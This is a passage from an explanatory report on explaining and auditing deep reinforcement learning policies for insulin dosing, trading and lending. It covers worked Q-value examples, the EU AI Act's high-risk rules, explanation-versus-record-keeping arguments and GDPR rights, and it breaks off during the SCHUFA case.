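# Explaining and auditing deep reinforcement learning policies in healthcare and finance

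## Deep reinforcement learning in medicine and finance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation in which the next is made. A doctor adjusting a drug dose hour by hour makes decisions of this kind, as does a trader selling a large block of shares over an afternoon. A reinforcement learning system learns a policy, which is a rule that maps the current situation to an action, whereas most machine learning predicts something, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the calculations behind it.

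Researchers have proposed deep reinforcement learning policies for intensive care, diabetes, trading, hedging and lending. In these fields, people are expected by law and professional practice to give reasons for their decisions and to record how they reached them. A trained network provides neither reasons nor records. The urgency of this problem depends on how widely these policies are used and which of them the law treats as high-risk, and it is easy to overstate both.

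### One dosing decision

Blood sugar swings in the hours after heart surgery, and levels that are too high or too low can harm patients. *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management*, a press release from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes GLUCOSE, a reinforcement learning system that recommends insulin doses for these patients. Its dosing decision is a convenient example for introducing the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

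The state is what the system observes when it makes a decision, such as the current glucose reading, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the dose. The reward is a number that scores what happened after each step, using a formula the designers have to write. In medicine, the reward usually stands in for a clinical outcome, such as symptom relief, survival or the return of a biomarker to normal, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine* (Banumathi, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025).

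Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's glucose is too high and the choice is between a small dose and a large one. Each hour in the target range scores 1, each hour above it scores 0, and each hour of dangerously low glucose scores −6. The small dose leaves the patient above the range for one hour and in range for the next two. The large dose brings glucose into range immediately but carries a one-in-five chance of a dangerous low in the second hour. The patient is in range in the third hour whether or not the low occurs.

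A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, the small dose has a total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71. The large dose has an expected reward in the second hour of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6) = −0.4, so its total is 1 + 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.81 × 1 = 1.45. These totals are Q-values, calculated here over only three hours. A Q-value is the expected total discounted reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value gives the small dose.

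The recommended dose can change even when the patient and the drug stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.5, the large dose scores higher, at 1.05 to 0.75. It also scores higher, at 1.81 to 1.71, when the discount factor is back at 0.9 and the penalty for a low is reduced from 6 to 4. The recommendation therefore depends partly on settings that someone chose before the patient arrived and that cannot be found in the patient's chart.

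In practice nobody hands the system these probabilities. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, estimates the values from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate for the large dose is 1.45, the next hour earns a reward of 1, and the best action after that has a value of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, this experience gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls to 1.423. Training repeats this kind of correction many thousands of times.

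Some policies are stochastic, meaning they assign a probability to each action instead of selecting a single one. Two patients in the same state may therefore receive different doses, which matters to anyone who later tries to reconstruct a decision.

When there are only a few states, the Q-values fit in a table and a person can look up the row for each state. Twenty measurements sorted into ten bands each give 10²⁰ possible states, and no hospital has records for more than a tiny fraction of them. A neural network replaces the table with a function that computes the values from the measurements, so experience with one patient also changes the estimates for similar patients. A deep Q-network does this for the Q-values, while actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value function together. The network makes it possible to use continuous measurements, images and long patient records, but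 there is no longer a table in which a person can look up the values.

Reinforcement learning systems typically learn by trial and error, in which the system acts, observes the result and adjusts. This is harmless in a game and workable in a simulated market, but it is not an acceptable way to learn insulin dosing on patients. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses records, in this case of the doses that clinicians gave and what followed. The records contain no information about doses nobody tried, but the network still produces Q-values for them, which may be too high. Conservative methods address this by lowering the estimated values of actions that the data barely cover. GLUCOSE combines a conservative method with a distributional one, which estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average.

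### Where the policies are in use

Many problems are easy to describe in terms of states, actions and rewards, which has encouraged imprecise claims about how widely reinforcement learning has been adopted. The last column of the table below gives the status of reinforcement learning specifically, because AI in general is far more widespread.

| Use | State | Action | Source of reward | Status of reinforcement learning |
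|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | Vital signs, laboratory results | Doses of fluids and drugs | Survival | Studied on past records |
| Insulin dosing | Glucose and other current patient data | Insulin dose | Time in a safe range | Studied in intensive care; proof-of-concept trials in type 2 diabetes |
| Order execution | Shares left to trade, time left, market prices | Size, timing and venue of each order | Low trading cost | Machine learning deployed; share of reinforcement learning unclear |
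| Portfolio choice | Prices and current holdings | New holdings | Return, adjusted for risk | Studied; funds use other machine learning in trading |
| Hedging | Position, price, time to expiry | Size of the offsetting position | Small losses, low trading cost | Studied; deployment unconfirmed |
| Credit pricing | Applicant's finances, market rates | Interest rate | Profit after defaults | Studied; deployment unconfirmed |
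| Credit limits | Balance and payment behaviour | Raise, keep or cut the limit | Profit after defaults | Studied; deployment unconfirmed |

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is the best-known medical case because of the AI Clinician, a system that learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from intensive-care records. In their review, Banumathi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has outperformed physicians' own policies for sepsis by identifying treatments from observed outcomes. Recorded outcomes can support an estimate of how well a policy would perform, but they cannot show that patients do better when it guides their care. The review is also a weak basis for strong conclusions because it followed no systematic protocol, and its stated methods exclude simulation papers in one place but allow "clinically relevant simulations" in another.

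Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing has reached proof-of-concept trials in type 2 diabetes, according to Banumathi and colleagues, who also point to proof-of-concept work on hormone therapy for prostate cancer. Such trials test whether an approach is workable, which is a long way from routine prescribing. Mount Sinai reports that GLUCOSE matched or outperformed experienced clinicians at keeping glucose in a safe range in tests on data from real intensive-care cases, even though it had only current data and the doctors had full histories. It does not account for nutrition, and its developers list clinical trials among their future steps.

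The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, studied four major proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money. It reported in *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* that 80% to 100% of their algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments such as futures and shares rely on machine learning. The models continuously predict an instrument's value, and the algorithm changes or cancels orders based on the prediction. According to a summary of AFM's *Machine Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (2023), they are mainly supervised learning models trained on order-book data (the queue of outstanding bids and offers). Because a price forecast is not a policy, the 80% to 100% figure is not a count of reinforcement learning and does not show that finance is far ahead of medicine in using it.

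When the regulator discusses reinforcement learning, it describes a hazard: such a model might develop behaviour that amounts to market manipulation without anyone intending it. A later report, the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets*, lists harmful outcomes from self-learning trading algorithms as a risk. However, the AFM defines a risk as something that can lead to undesirable outcomes, so the listing is not evidence that a given firm runs such an algorithm today.

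Order execution is probably the most natural financial use of deep reinforcement learning. A fund that wants to sell a million shares will push the price down if it sells them all at once, but risks the market moving if it waits. Each sale also changes the conditions for the next. The trade publication Global Trading reports that some brokers and large investors, such as pension and hedge funds, have built machine learning models to split these orders across venues and times, while most algorithmic trading at banks and large market makers still runs on fairly transparent rules. Its account does not separate reinforcement learning from other machine learning, so the share of these models that use reinforcement learning is unknown.

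There is a large academic literature on reinforcement learning for portfolio choice. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) surveys it, along with work on trading systems, and assesses the strengths and weaknesses of existing methods. Evidence of what funds do in practice comes from the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Hedge Fund Use of AI Report* (2024), which drew on information from six funds, including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater. It found that hedge funds use AI and machine learning to assist in trading decisions, and that some have done so for years. "Assist" could mean anything from showing an analyst a signal to placing orders automatically.

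Hedging means holding an offsetting position so that a bank loses little when something it has sold, such as an option, rises in price. Every adjustment costs money, so a hedger must weigh the cost of trading now against exposure later, a trade-off that reinforcement learning can be used to optimise. The consultancy EY writes that reinforcement learning "may provide added value in dynamic hedging" compared with traditional methods, in both profit and the variability of results. This claim is tentative and comes from a firm with a commercial interest rather than from a trading desk.

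Lending is the least settled case. Deep reinforcement learning suits the problem because setting an interest rate or credit limit has delayed consequences. For example, a higher limit may bring in interest for a year and then lead to a default. It is unclear whether any lender lets a learned policy set rates or limits for live customers.

Supervisors' surveys give a general picture of AI use in finance. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports results from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of 118 firms, 75% already used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and a further 10% planned to within three years. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17%. Nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of what they deployed. The UK government's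 *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cited the 75% figure, which was still the latest available, and noted that the Bank and the FCA had a new survey under way. The published results are anonymised and grouped by sector, so they don't show what a particular bank runs.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a newer international survey, does cover reinforcement learning. Respondents reported using it less widely than generative AI (71%) or agentic AI (52%), and more than half of that 52% were still piloting agentic AI. Agentic AI here generally means systems built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps, whereas an "agent" in reinforcement learning is the system that chooses the actions, so the figures for the two should not be added together. On the public evidence, deep reinforcement learning policies are a small and mostly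 experimental part of AI in both medicine and finance, so there is still time to decide what a hospital or bank should have to show before it relies on one.

### Who needs to understand the policy

An interpretable policy is one that a person can read and follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a set of rules. After a policy is trained, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of its behaviour, such as a chart of which measurements weighed most in choosing a dose. Because this explanation is separate from the policy that acts, it may not match the policy. How well it matches is usually called faithfulness.

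An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system received, which version ran, what it decided and who intervened. Having one is separate from having a model that people can understand. A bank could keep a perfect audit trail for a network that no one understands, and a clinic could use a decision tree that everyone can read without recording when someone overruled it.

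Three groups need explanations of these policies, and each needs something different. The people affected, such as a patient who received a dose or an applicant whom a bank turned down, need reasons about their own case, in words they can use to object or to do better next time. Supervising professionals, such as doctors, credit officers and traders, can follow a recommendation or override it, often with minutes or less to decide. They need to know whether that particular recommendation is trustworthy, including what the system may have missed. Validators and regulators include a bank's independent model-checking team, the body that certifies a medical device, and the authority that investigates after something has gone wrong. They need to know how the policy behaves across thousands of cases and whether the records are complete enough to reconstruct its decisions.

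Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and sorts the methods by what they explain: a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. An explanation that suits one audience is often inadequate for another. For example, an explanation of one action may satisfy a patient but be of little use to a validator, while a summary of the whole policy can reassure a regulator without telling an applicant why the bank refused her.

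### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its strictest requirements short of a ban on high-risk systems. Some requirements apply to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and others to deployers, which are organisations such as banks and hospitals that use a system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws in Annex I and the product needs an independent assessment. With some exceptions, it is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

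Both tests turn on what a system is for. Reinforcement learning as such is neither in nor out.

Point 5 of Annex III to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is the part relevant to finance. It covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The word "pricing" appears only in the insurance entry, and the European Commission has read that difference strictly. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not classify a system that only prices credit as high-risk, even if it relies on data from a creditworthiness assessment. A system that assesses creditworthiness and prices credit in one integrated process would be high-risk.

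A deep reinforcement learning policy can be hard to place on either side of that line. If a bank scores applicants with one model and a separate policy turns the score into an interest rate, the scoring model is high-risk and the policy is not. But suppose a single network, trained on profit net of defaults, sets the rate directly from the applicant's finances. To estimate profit well, its Q-values have to reflect how likely the applicant is to repay. A supervisor could reasonably call that an assessment of creditworthiness. None of the draft's examples covers such a case.

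The draft is clearer about credit limits. It counts extending a credit line or card limit as an essential service, so a policy that evaluates customers' creditworthiness in order to raise their limits would be high-risk. It excludes premium credit cards and systems that only monitor exposures for the bank's internal prudential purposes after the bank has granted the credit. A provider who claims to serve only non-essential products has to demonstrate this to the authority, and a system with mixed uses counts as high-risk. The draft was issued for consultation in May 2026, and the Commission may still change it.

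Annex III does not list trading, and under the draft guidelines, buying stocks and securities, margin trading and access to complex instruments are not essential services. This exclusion covers even systems that decide who may borrow against their securities to trade, although such systems control access to money. Policies for execution, portfolio choice and hedging are therefore not subject to the Act's high-risk duties. They are still subject to other supervision, and the AFM has warned that poor explainability makes it harder for trading firms to comply with existing organisational requirements.

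Medical AI is classed as high-risk mostly through the product route. The vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including clinical decision-support software, need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that this makes them automatically high-risk. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), devices in Class IIa and above meet the notified-body test, while the simplest Class I devices do not. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) of the device regulations do not meet it either. That exception matters here because a hospital with its own data scientists and patient records is a likely place for a dosing policy to be developed.

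The high-risk rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Medical devices stayed within the high-risk regime, although industry associations had asked for device law alone to set the requirements. The European Parliament had also proposed moving the device regulations to the section of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, but only the machinery rules were moved there. Device manufacturers must therefore comply with both device law and the Act, though the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection and the Act's requirements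 can be reduced. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework, so the arrangement could change again before it takes effect.

The postponement also gives developers more time to put systems on the market before the Act's rules apply to them. A system already on the market before its start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. For software that developers expect to retrain on new data, whether the Act applies will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

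## The argument for demanding explanations and records

The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, but the moral argument behind them applies already, and it applies outside the EU too. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. People may contest decisions that harm them.
2. To contest a decision, a person needs the reasons for it.
3. A system that does well on average can still make errors, or discriminate, in ways that the average conceals.
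4. Someone must be answerable for each decision.
5. Therefore, systems that cannot supply reasons and records should not make such decisions.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the first four steps, because an unexplained system might save enough lives to be worth using anyway. Anyone who accepts the conclusion also assumes either that unexplained decisions do more harm than the system does good, or that a system with reasons and records would perform about as well. Much of the disagreement is about this unstated assumption, although critics have also attacked the individual premises.

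The argument for demanding explanations also depends on what counts as one. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. It has to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. For an insulin dose, an explanation could name the glucose reading as the main factor or establish that a slightly lower reading would have led to a smaller dose.

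An explanation must hold up when someone checks it, but no one has to follow the calculations inside the network, just as courts do not ask a doctor which of her neurons fired. Suppose a hospital says a patient got the large dose because her glucose was above 200. An auditor can lower the recorded glucose to 195, run the network again and see whether it still recommends the large dose. If it does, the explanation was wrong for that case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a regulator could require explanations to hold in a set proportion of cases, which would allow more complex logic in the few cases that need it.

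They consider such explanations generally technically feasible, though sometimes onerous. One difficulty is that a clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables, while doctors use a single term, such as sepsis, for a combination of many of them. Designers therefore have to list the terms people will want to ask about and train the system to recognise them, which is much harder after a dispute has begun.

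### Contesting a decision

Few people dispute the first premise, but it applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society expects an explanation when a decision has affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is some reason to suspect one. These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify asking for an explanation even when the evidence of a mistake is fairly weak. An investor who loses a client's money may well owe an explanation of their strategy, but someone who loses their own savings does not.

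By this standard, a hospital that uses an insulin policy owes its patients explanations when something seems to have gone wrong, and a lender whose policy cuts credit limits owes its borrowers the same. A proprietary trader hedging its own positions owes the public very little, although a supervisor worried about market manipulation has separate grounds for requesting an explanation.

The law does not always require reasons. In the United States, a judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. If jurors may keep silent about such grave matters, it is fair to ask why a network should have to meet a higher standard. One answer is that the law shields jurors partly because public pressure could push them towards popular but legally wrong verdicts, and software does not face that pressure. The law also shields juries because challenges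 to their reasoning would slow down the courts. This second reason applies to machines too, because explanations take time and money no matter who produces them.

The second premise, that people need reasons to contest a decision, is central for consumer groups. BEUC, the European umbrella body for more than 40 national consumer organisations, treats an explanation as the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress (*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). It wants consumers to first ask the company for an explanation and then, if the answer suggests a breach, complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act. It also wants companies to explain significant automated decisions without being asked and, when they refuse because they think they owe no explanation, to give their reasons within a short deadline.

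BEUC bases its case on legislation and court rulings. It offers no figures on how often explanations lead to successful complaints, so its claim that explanations will discourage companies from using discriminatory criteria is a prediction. Still, an applicant who does not know that a lender used the wrong income figure cannot correct it.

Medicine does not fit this premise well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled account of why it helps. Some bioethicists conclude that patients need proof that a treatment works rather than an explanation of how. They add that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials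 later showed that they were wrong.

However, a doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she gave it to this patient. She might say that he has bipolar disorder and that two other drugs have failed. This is the kind of explanation Doshi-Velez and colleagues have in mind, and it needs no theory of the drug's mechanism. The bioethicists can respond that experienced doctors often adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses using judgments they could not fully spell out. They do, but a colleague can question the doctor about those judgments and argue for a different choice. The comparison with lithium is therefore a good reason to stop asking for the mechanism, but a much weaker reason to stop asking why this patient got this dose.

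Strict liability also allows a person injured by a badly designed product to recover damages without showing how the manufacturer came to design it that way. A similar rule for AI would compensate some victims, but it works best when the injury is obvious and its cause is clear. Patients in intensive care sometimes get worse after the right dose and improve after the wrong one, so the outcome alone often does not reveal whether anyone made a mistake.

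People may also be given the reasons for a decision and still be unable to judge it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two problems that calls for explanation often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it, and nonintuitive if they can understand its rules but cannot see why those rules make sense. For example, a policy might lower a customer's credit limit when she starts paying her bill on a different day of the month. The bank can state this rule in one sentence, but the customer still can't tell whether it is fair. People usually judge rules by intuition, which works when a rule is obviously good or bad but fails when it is merely strange, and much of the value of machine learning comes from strange patterns.

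Selbst and Barocas therefore want documentation of how people built the model, including the options they considered and rejected. Such records are particularly useful for reinforcement learning. In the invented insulin example, the recommendation switched from the small dose to the large one when the penalty for a dangerous low fell from 6 to 4. An explanation that named the patient's glucose as the main factor would be accurate but would leave out that someone chose the penalty. The patient might object to that choice, and she would need the development records to find out who made it and why.

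### Errors behind a good average

A hypothetical example illustrates the third premise. Clinicians keep 800 of 1,000 patients in a safe glucose range, including 80 of the 100 who have kidney disease. A new policy keeps 860 of the 1,000 in range, but only 50 of the 100 with kidney disease. The policy is better overall but much worse for patients with kidney disease.

Critics of explainability can accept all this and still doubt that explanations are the way to find such failures. In the example, a chart showing that glucose had the most influence on each dose could look sensible for every patient, while a table of results by kidney function would expose the problem. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, without suitable explanation methods, rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve what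 people usually want from explanations. They caution against requiring explainability of models in clinical use.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues go further and argue that explanations can make matters worse. They criticize post-hoc explanations, in which a second algorithm learns to imitate the outputs of the first and developers present its simpler logic as the explanation. The imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Its reasons may therefore differ from those that produced the decision, leaving doctors with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. A tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels in a scan, can also produce a quite different explanation. Interpretable models largely escape this criticism because people can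 read the rule the model actually uses, which is part of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using them.

Both papers date from 2021 and concern medical AI in general, so their criticisms may not fit every method that researchers now apply to policies. But a later review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still lists instability, limited fidelity to the underlying model and insufficient clinical validation among the weaknesses of current methods.

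One reply to the critics is that testing finds only the failures that testers think to measure. They can compare results by kidney function, race, age or sex only if someone has recorded that information. A system can reconstruct race, age and sex from shopping habits or use of health care even when the developer has removed them from the data, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the law to let developers collect them only for checking. They also argue that statistical evidence works best when people can specify in advance everything they care about. A reinforcement learning reward is an attempt at such a specification, and often a rough one. If designers train a policy to maximise time in the target range and then test it on the same measure, the test will also miss anything the reward left out.

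A model that scores well on past data can still be unsafe to use, as a well-known example from hospitals shows. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. The pattern was real, because hospitals typically sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Checking the predictions against past records would therefore have made the model look better, but a hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients. Doctors who can read a model's rules have a chance of catching this kind of mistake before anyone acts on it.

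Defenders of testing respond that the model correctly learned who dies under existing care, and that deciding whom to admit is a separate use that needs its own test. This is a fair answer, but a reinforcement learning policy always intervenes, so by this reasoning good results on past records are never enough. Babic and colleagues themselves call for well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, that measure how a system performs when its intended users operate it. The developers of GLUCOSE still list clinical trials as a future step, and the sepsis policies have mostly been tested only on past records. A hospital that stops demanding explanations on these grounds must demand trials instead, and few such policies have met that requirement.

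Babic and colleagues also make an exception for cases such as a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses an algorithm to decide who gets one. They would have the hospital use an interpretable model from the outset, even a less accurate one, because fairness requires clear reasons settled in advance. They contrast this with detecting an irregular heartbeat, where accuracy matters more than understanding. Setting credit limits seems closer to the dialysis case, since a lender also decides who gets something and who goes without. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, say that legislators should openly face the loss of accuracy that interpretable models can bring, instead of settling for post-hoc explanations that conceal it.

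Other bioethicists argue that a less accurate system that doctors can understand may lead to better results for patients than a more accurate one that they cannot. This needs to be tested in experiments with clinicians, and a good explanation can't replace those tests. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* says that an explanation's faithfulness, the user's comprehension and the patient's benefit are different properties, and that evidence of one does not establish the others.

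### Explaining a decision and recording it

People often defend explanations by saying that they make someone answerable, which is the fourth premise. Babic and colleagues think this connection is weak. A modern system may contain several black-box components, and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each one. If those explanations are inaccurate, they can mislead the investigation.

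A record supplies much of what an investigator needs. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability, separately from explainability, as the degree to which people can trace every decision to a specific version of a model. An investigator can trace a decision this way without understanding it. The definition is narrower than the fourth premise, since a version number does not identify the person who approved the dose.

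Keeping records takes more planning for machines than for people. A doctor who wrote nothing down can still give her reasons if a patient sues, although people are notoriously inaccurate about why they did things. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an AI system does not automatically store information about its decisions. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what to keep, but if they do, they can store the inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly.

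A decision can be fully recorded without being explained. Suppose a network recommends an insulin dose for a hospital patient. The hospital keeps every measurement the network received, the version that ran, any random number it drew, the dose and the name of the nurse who approved it, but nobody can explain why the network recommended that dose.

In the second case, a bank uses a short decision tree to cut a customer's credit limit. An employee tells her, correctly, that her balance stayed above 80% of the limit for three months. The bank doesn't save the balance it used or the version of the tree, and it replaces the tree the following week.

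| Premise | Insulin dose: recorded but unexplained | Credit limit: explained but unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| People may contest harmful decisions | Satisfied: the patient can prove what happened | Weakly: the customer has only her word and the bank's |
| Contesting needs reasons | Not satisfied at first, though tests on the stored data may supply some | Satisfied, as long as nobody disputes the reason |
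| Averages can hide errors | Satisfied: auditors can compare groups of patients | Not satisfied: auditors have no cases to compare |
| Someone must be answerable | Largely satisfied: the record identifies the version and the nurse | Not satisfied: nobody can establish which rule ran or who approved it |

The record of the dose is more useful than one might expect, because people can often use it to work towards an explanation later. An expert can load the stored measurements, change one and see whether the dose changes. But nobody can recover the customer's original data from the sentence the employee gave her, and that explanation would have sounded just as convincing if the bank had used the wrong balance.

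The objections from medicine also barely weaken the case for demanding records. Lithium's unknown mechanism is no reason to stop recording who receives it, and people who want rigorous testing need records to do it. The main drawbacks of keeping records are the storage they require and the risk to privacy, since stored data can leak. When a party has kept too few records, courts can draw conclusions against whoever should have had the information, or hold an organisation liable for unreasonable record-keeping. The fifth step of the argument is therefore considerably stronger for records than for explanations.

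### How financial authorities weigh explanation against performance

Financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, but some have begun to worry that strict rules would prevent firms from using helpful models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, proposes a way to relax the requirement. The paper does not necessarily reflect the views of the bank or its members.

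A review of guidance on managing model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States found that only a couple of the documents mention explainability outright. Most imply it, for example by requiring independent validators to judge whether a model is conceptually sound. Firms must also apply stricter checks to riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to get a high risk rating, so the demand for explanation is strongest for the models that are hardest to explain.

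As a first step, a supervisor could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in various scenarios. A bolder proposal would let a firm use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models and the risks of the use are acceptable. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring and closer human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the model in extreme conditions, and for high-impact uses the firm would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly.

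Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the funds a bank must hold against losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter floor under the results. A floor limits the damage from a mistake that nobody can detect by reading the model. In a hypothetical case where the standard method requires €100 million and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least €80 million even if its model calculates €60 million.

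Other authorities link the depth of explanation to the stakes. cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system* notes that FINMA, the Swiss regulator, made explainability one of the key points for banks in its December 2024 communication on AI. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, FINMA looked more closely at applications whose decisions firms had to justify to clients, investors or supervisors. They also summarise July 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Insurers' options under that guidance include using complex systems only to challenge and refine traditional models, and considering simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools are limited.

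A reinforcement learning policy would have trouble qualifying for the waiver because it is much harder to show that a policy is "unambiguously better." A bank can compare two default-prediction models by waiting to see which borrowers default. When a policy sets credit limits, the bank sees only what happened at the limit it chose, not what would have happened at another. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have also questioned whether complex models always predict better than interpretable ones.

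Waivers would also depend on close supervision, and supervisors are not yet well placed to provide it. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports on a paper that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, sent to the G20 in October 2025. The board said authorities were still in the early stages of tracking AI risks, and that problems with model governance were particularly hard to monitor, partly because data were limited.

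The proposed safeguards mostly address hidden errors and answerability. They do little for the first two premises, since a circuit breaker does not tell an applicant why the bank refused her. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that guidance should cover simple explanations for customers and channels for complaints, and they accept that unexplainable models would make both harder to provide. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) argue in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that the choice is not simply between accuracy and explainability, and they add compliance as a third consideration. Where the law entitles an applicant to reasons, a lender cannot substitute better predictions for them.

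## Reasons owed to the person affected

In the European Union, a person's right to reasons for an automated decision comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act adds a narrower right. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. None of these laws mentions reinforcement learning, and each is better suited to systems that score people than to policies that choose what to do about them.

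### When the GDPR applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody invokes the right.

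The three exceptions allow an organisation to automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case the organisation must have safeguards in place.

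Under the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions, a hospital that let a policy set insulin doses on its own would need each patient's explicit consent or a specific law allowing it. If a nurse properly reviews every dose, the prohibition no longer applies, but the patient also largely loses the GDPR's right to an explanation.

That right is in Article 15(1)(h), which does not use the word "explanation". On request, an organisation must tell a person that it makes automated decisions about her, and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the same information in advance, when the organisation collects her data or obtains it from someone else. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to have individual decisions explained. By 2024, opinion was moving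 towards recognising such a right, according to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society.

### When a score is itself a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from an agency. If only the lender's refusal counts as a decision, the agency owes the applicant no explanation, and the lender cannot give her one because it does not know how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, dealt with this gap.

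A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

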